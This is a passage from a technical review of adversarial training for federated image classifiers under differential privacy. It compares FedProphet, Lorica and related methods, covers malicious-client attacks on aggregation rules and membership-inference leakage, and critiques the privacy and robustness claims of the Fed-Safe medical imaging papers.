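Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues had warned in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that phones might not see each example often enough for adversarial training, and that nobody knew how the method would behave on uneven data. Zizzo and colleagues met both problems when they moved to FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits divided among 3,500 users. They selected three clients per round for 2,500 rounds, so the average client took part about twice, making one pass over its data each time. When clients altered half or all of their examples from the start, training did not converge.

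Training did work when clients altered 10% of their examples for the first 200 rounds and a larger share afterwards. The attack was again PGD with r = 0.3.

| Training on FE-MNIST | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FedAvg | 0.0% | 82.6% |
| Federated, 10% altered, then 50% | 27.7% | 74.8% |
| Federated, 10% altered, then 80% | 33.7% | 72.3% |
| Centralised adversarial training | 37.2% | 82.1% |

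The federated model's accuracy under attack was within four points of the centralised model's, but its accuracy on unaltered images was ten points lower. The centralised model lost almost no accuracy on these images. All the adversarially trained models lost a further 10 to 20% of robust accuracy when the attacker used 100 steps and 40 random restarts. Zizzo and colleagues could not explain this drop. Robustness also varied between clients, and those with lower accuracy on unaltered images tended to be less robust.

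Finding the right schedule took several training runs, and the result also depended on the batch size. A real federation can't easily repeat this search, because nobody can inspect the clients' data. Under differential privacy, each trial run on private data also uses some of the privacy budget.

### Fitting the training into a small device

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations to alter a batch and another to learn from it. If the client alters every example, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. *SAFE* (2026), which trains classifiers for brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM instead to reduce the clients' computation to about twice the usual amount. However, Kairouz and colleagues note that adversarial training typically protects only against the kind of example it used, so a developer who trains with FGSM should still test with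 PGD and AutoAttack.

Memory can be a harder limit than computation. Adversarial training works better with large networks, and a device that can't hold the whole network has to keep moving parts of it to and from storage, once for every attack step. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedProphet*, avoid this by training the network in pieces:

1. The server cuts the network into modules small enough for the weakest device. For VGG16, a standard image network, this reduces the memory needed from 302 MB to about 60 MB.
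2. Clients adversarially train the first module, using a temporary output layer to compute a loss.
3. They freeze it and measure how far an attack on its input can move its output.
4. They use that distance, multiplied by an adjustable factor, as the perturbation limit for the next module's input, and continue through the network. Devices with spare capacity train several modules at once.

Suppose a change of at most r₀ to the image moves the first module's output by at most r₁, a change of at most r₁ to that output moves the second module's output by at most r₂, and so on. If the last module withstands any change within the limit for its input, the whole network withstands any change of at most r₀ to the image. In practice, the method does not certify this robustness, because the clients measure r₁ and the later limits with attacks that may miss the worst case. The server also averages the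 measurements and may then scale them down, because large limits reduce accuracy.

Tang and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. For each client, 80% of the data came from about a fifth of the classes. Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects in 256 categories. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at r = 8/255, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

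| Method | CIFAR-10, mixed devices | CIFAR-10, mostly weak devices | Caltech-256, mixed devices | Caltech-256, mostly weak devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every client trains the whole network | 56.8% (79.7%) | 56.8% (79.7%) | 19.8% (46.6%) | 19.8% (46.6%) |
| Weak clients train part of the network (FedRolex) | 54.1% (67.1%) | 53.3% (66.4%) | 11.8% (30.2%) | 5.8% (12.5%) |
| Strong clients pass robustness to the rest (FedRBN) | 42.9% (84.8%) | 43.0% (86.7%) | 3.1% (78.4%) | 1.4% (78.8%) |
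| FedProphet | 59.2% (77.8%) | 59.5% (76.5%) | 19.7% (45.0%) | 14.9% (43.4%) |

FedProphet nearly matched or exceeded full adversarial training in three of the four settings and finished 1.9 to 10.8 times faster. On Caltech-256 with mostly weak devices, its robust accuracy fell by five points, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it maintains the accuracy and robustness of full training. FedRBN had by far the best ordinary accuracy on Caltech-256, but AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy there to zero, which shows why a federation can't leave the heavy computation to a few strong clients.

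### Newer methods for uneven data

Most recent methods let clients share some of what they learn about attacks and keep the rest personal. The defence of Xiong and colleagues, described earlier, uses a penalty to keep clients' models close to the global model. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) gives each client its own generator of perturbations, on the reasoning that the most damaging change differs between clients with different data. The generator alters a text's numerical representation, not its wording, so the method does not directly test the changes a spammer could make.

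Clients with very little data can train prompts for a public model. Zhai and colleagues tested their federated method, FedAPT, on eleven datasets with one to sixteen examples per class. It consistently outperformed five other methods under 100-step PGD, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Image-side prompts performed better with uneven data than text-side prompts.

Qi and colleagues report the most detailed training and upload times for their method, *Lorica*, which shares an adapter and keeps the classifier private. They trained a medium-sized vision transformer on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in vehicles. Compared with ordinary federated adversarial training, Lorica reduced the time per pass over the data from 1,130 to 800 seconds and the upload time from 13.8 to 0.7 seconds. Five passes in each of 50 rounds would still take about 56 hours. The next table gives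 the accuracy of four methods on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients.

| Method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with PGD training | 39.3% | 45.9% | 42.5% |
| FedProx with Gen-AF, a method for pretrained models | 54.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Sylva, Lorica's predecessor | 59.0% | 52.9% | 55.0% |
| Lorica | 60.8% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The improvement of up to 35.3% in robustness reported in the abstract is relative to the first row. Against Sylva, the gain is 2.5 percentage points. But the attack in the first row can't have worked properly, because the model was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and an attacker can always leave an image unaltered. On CIFAR-100, the same method was 12.5% accurate on unaltered images and 25.3% accurate under PGD. The single-step attack also lowered Lorica's accuracy more than PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.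 A stronger test might give the same ranking of methods, but the robust accuracies would probably be lower.

The data was also less uneven than the description suggests. Researchers often draw each client's share of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller parameter makes the data more uneven. Qi and colleagues used a parameter of 10 in this test. With ten classes, the shares then average 10% and typically vary by about three percentage points. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* used a parameter of 0.1, at which the shares typically vary by about 21 points. Every method got worse when Qi and colleagues made the data more uneven.

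### Clients who sabotage robustness

Kairouz and colleagues also suggested that malicious clients might undermine adversarial training. Zizzo and colleagues tested this on three aggregation rules that try to exclude bad updates. Against two of them, the attackers estimated the mean and spread of the honest updates and sent values slightly to one side of the mean. Each of these values looks normal, but together they pull the average in one direction.

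With 24 attackers among 51 clients, MNIST accuracy on unaltered images under the Trimmed Mean rule fell only from 99.0% to 94.0%. Robust accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.2% at best, then dropped further. Bulyan, a stricter rule, kept 79.0% robust accuracy against 12 attackers. An operator who monitored only accuracy on unaltered images would have noticed little in either case. The clipping in user-level DP probably wouldn't stop this attack, since the malicious updates are about as long as honest ones. Group privacy gives no useful guarantee against so many attackers.

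The attack on Krum, which picks a single client's update, was more deceptive. The attackers trained their model to produce very large output scores, which make the gradient of the loss vanish, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier multiplied by 1,000. They changed only one small layer so that Krum would still accept the update. On MNIST, the global model appeared to have 82.0% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but only 0.3% when the researchers scaled the scores back down before computing gradients. Attackers can therefore cause gradient masking in a federated model deliberately, and an operator who tests with PGD alone may approve a model that has almost no robustness.

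### What robust training reveals

Adversarial training fits the model to a whole neighbourhood around each training record, which gives each record more influence on the model. Cresswell reports that Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six defences against adversarial examples, and that all six made membership inference more successful than against an undefended model. *Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) cites an experiment by Mejia, Gamble and colleagues in which adversarial training made other privacy attacks, including reconstruction of training data, about ten times as effective.

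A simple attack shows how the leak can arise. Someone who holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set alters it with PGD, and guesses "yes" if the model still classifies it correctly. If half the records they test were in the training set, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + (a − b)/2,

where a is robust accuracy on training records and b is robust accuracy on new ones. Suppose a model has 90% robust accuracy on its training records and 45% on new ones. The guess is then right 72.5% of the time. If the same model's ordinary accuracy is 100% on training records and 95% on new ones, the same test without PGD is right only 52.5% of the time. Adversarially trained networks often have a wide gap of this kind because of overfitting.

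Differential privacy limits the accuracy of every such test. With δ = 0 and equal prior odds of membership and non-membership, nobody can guess membership correctly more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. The limit also applies to an adversarially trained model, provided the privacy calculation correctly accounts for the altered copies of the training examples.

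### Several copies of a record, clipped once

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to length C before adding noise. Adversarial training turns one record into several versions, xᵢ₁ to xᵢₖ, which may include the original. Since they all come from the same record, they have to count as one contribution. The trainer averages their gradients and clips the average:

gᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ ∇L(θ, xᵢⱼ, yᵢ)

θ ← θ − (η/B)[Σᵢ gᵢ/max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + σCz].

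Here the gradient is with respect to the parameters, B is the expected number of records in the group, and z is standard Gaussian noise. Adding or removing a record still changes the sum by at most C, so the same σ gives the same ε as in ordinary DP-SGD.

For example, let C = 1, and suppose the original image has the gradient (0.6, 0) and its adversarial copy has (3, 4). Their average is (1.8, 2), which clipping shortens to about (0.67, 0.74), of length 1. A trainer who treated the copies as separate records would clip them to (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and add both, giving a sum of length 1.44. With k copies, the sum could reach length kC, so the noise would have to be k times larger. Without that increase, σ = 4 with four copies per record would protect each record only as well as σ = 1.

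Averaging the separately clipped gradients is also safe, because the average can't be longer than C. In the example, the average is (0.6, 0.4), which has length 0.72. The record then has less influence than the noise is scaled to hide, but the large adversarial gradient no longer dominates the direction.

The argument requires each altered copy to depend only on its own record and the current model. The model is the output of earlier private steps, so using it to run PGD causes no additional privacy loss. But if the trainer computed a single perturbation from the whole batch and added it to every image, one record could influence all the gradients, and clipping them individually would no longer bound its effect. A perturbation generator that all clients train together has the same problem, so it needs its own clipping and noise.

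User-level DP is simpler to combine with adversarial training. The server clips the client's whole update, so the client can generate any number of adversarial examples without affecting the guarantee. Other messages from clients to the server still need protection. In FedProphet, for example, clients also report their ordinary and robust accuracy and how far attacks move each module's output, all of which are computed from private data.

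### The cost of both

Combining differential privacy with adversarial training multiplies the extra computation each requires. The private language model of McMahan and colleagues took about 60 times as much computation as the non-private one. If its clients also trained entirely on ten-step PGD examples, that would increase by a factor of about 11, to about 660 times. Adversarial training may also need more rounds, which would require more noise in each round to keep the same ε.

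The effect on accuracy is less predictable. On MNIST at ε = 3.8, Hayes and colleagues found that adding adversarial training to private training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but harder datasets leave less room for such a drop. Adversarial copies have a higher loss and therefore tend to have larger gradients, so clipping removes more from them than from ordinary examples. It may discard much of what the ten attack steps produced.

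Clients with unusual data could lose the most accuracy when federated training combines DP-SGD with adversarial training. Cresswell reviews evidence that DP-SGD widens differences in accuracy between groups, because clipping mainly shortens the gradients of rare and difficult examples, and that adversarial training widens differences between classes. Whether the two effects add up in a federation still needs to be tested, with accuracy measured for each client because an average could hide the differences.

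### Private federated models under attack

One research group has attacked federated medical imaging models trained with privacy noise. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network with three clients on brain scans and on microscope images of lymph node tissue. One client followed the protocol during training, then used its own model to craft inputs meant to fool the other clients' models. *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) reports the same PGD results and adds a stronger attack, so the two papers amount to one experiment. *Fed-Safe* uses similar data and the same type of network, but adds adversarial training.

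| | First two papers | *Fed-Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Unit that the privacy formulas protect | One record, where defined | One record |
| Where the noise goes | Clients' parameters and, in the second paper, the model the server returns | Clients' parameters and the model the server returns |
| Adversarial training | No | Yes |
| Comparison without noise | No | Yes |
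| Attack that takes the noise into account | Partly | No |

In the second paper, the attacker prepares during the last ten rounds of training. In each round, it uses the new global model to improve a stored change to the images it plans to alter, and after training it starts the attack from that change. Since each round's model contains different noise, the stored change probably tends to exploit weaknesses that persist despite the noise. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed, averaged over the clients, with r = 0.05.

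| Images | Accuracy before the attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | One step from the stored change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (brain scans) | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Glioma (brain scans) | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 70.6% |
| Lymph node tissue | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

These models were clearly still vulnerable despite the noise. But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the stored change, because PGD moved each pixel by only 0.001 per step. In 20 steps it could move a pixel at most 0.02 from its random starting point, well short of the limit. Darzi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on the other clients than on the attacker's own model, and attributed this to differential privacy, though they still call it a "not very reliable" option. Uneven data also makes clients' models differ, and the experiment had no model trained the same way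 without noise, so it can't show whether differential privacy helped at all.

*Fed-Safe* makes that comparison and reaches a more favourable conclusion. According to its abstract, distributed noise achieves security comparable to conventional adversarial training and needs fewer retraining samples. But after combining the clients' noisy models, the federation also retrains the global model on adversarial examples, and the server then sends each client a copy with different noise. The paper therefore compares adversarial training with and without noise.

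The results of that comparison are mixed. At the largest attack setting, the attacker's average success on the MRI scans fell from 27% with conventional adversarial training to 15% with the added noise. On the tissue images it rose from 32% to 34%, and on the attacker's own model it rose from 54% to 65%. A separate test measured attack success with and without differential privacy:

| r | Tissue, no DP | Tissue, DP | MRI, no DP | MRI, DP |
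|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.07 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 0.3% |

*Fed-Safe* labels the first column ε, a symbol it uses for both privacy and the size of an attack. The text refers to "attack values", so the column almost certainly lists perturbation limits, not privacy budgets.

The improvement on tissue images is small, about 2.6 percentage points on average. The MRI result is much better but hard to believe. Raising the perturbation limit sevenfold did not change the attack's success rate, which suggests that the attack had stopped working or the model had stopped responding to its input. *Fed-Safe* counts an attack as successful when the predicted label changes, so a model that gave every scan the same label would get a perfect score. Enough noise in the parameters could produce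 such a model, and the paper does not report the private versions' accuracy on unaltered images, which could rule this out.

The privacy guarantee is also doubtful. *Fed-Safe* sets the noise by assuming that changing one of a client's n records moves its trained parameters by at most 2C/n, where C is the maximum length of the parameter vector. This bound would follow if training on all the records gave the average of the models trained on each record separately, and the paper states this as an equation. The equation is false even for a model with one parameter w and two records with losses w² and 9(w − 1)². Training on each record separately gives w = 0 and w = 1, which average 0.5, but training on both together gives w = 0.9. For a neural network, clipping the parameters guarantees only that changing one record moves them by at most 2C. A hospital with 500 records could therefore need 500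 times as much noise for the stated guarantee.

The server sends each client a differently perturbed copy of the model, so an input crafted on one copy may fail on another. An attacker could also adapt to this noise by adding fresh noise to their own copy many times and looking for a change to the input that fools most of the versions, or by using the stored change from the group's other paper. *Fed-Safe* reports neither attack.

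Separating the effects of differential privacy and adversarial training would require four models trained on the same division of data: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both. The private models would need a stated ε and δ and a correct bound on each record's or client's influence. Comparing all four at similar accuracy on unmodified inputs, under AutoAttack and attacks from a participating client, would show whether the privacy noise increases or reduces the protection from adversarial training.
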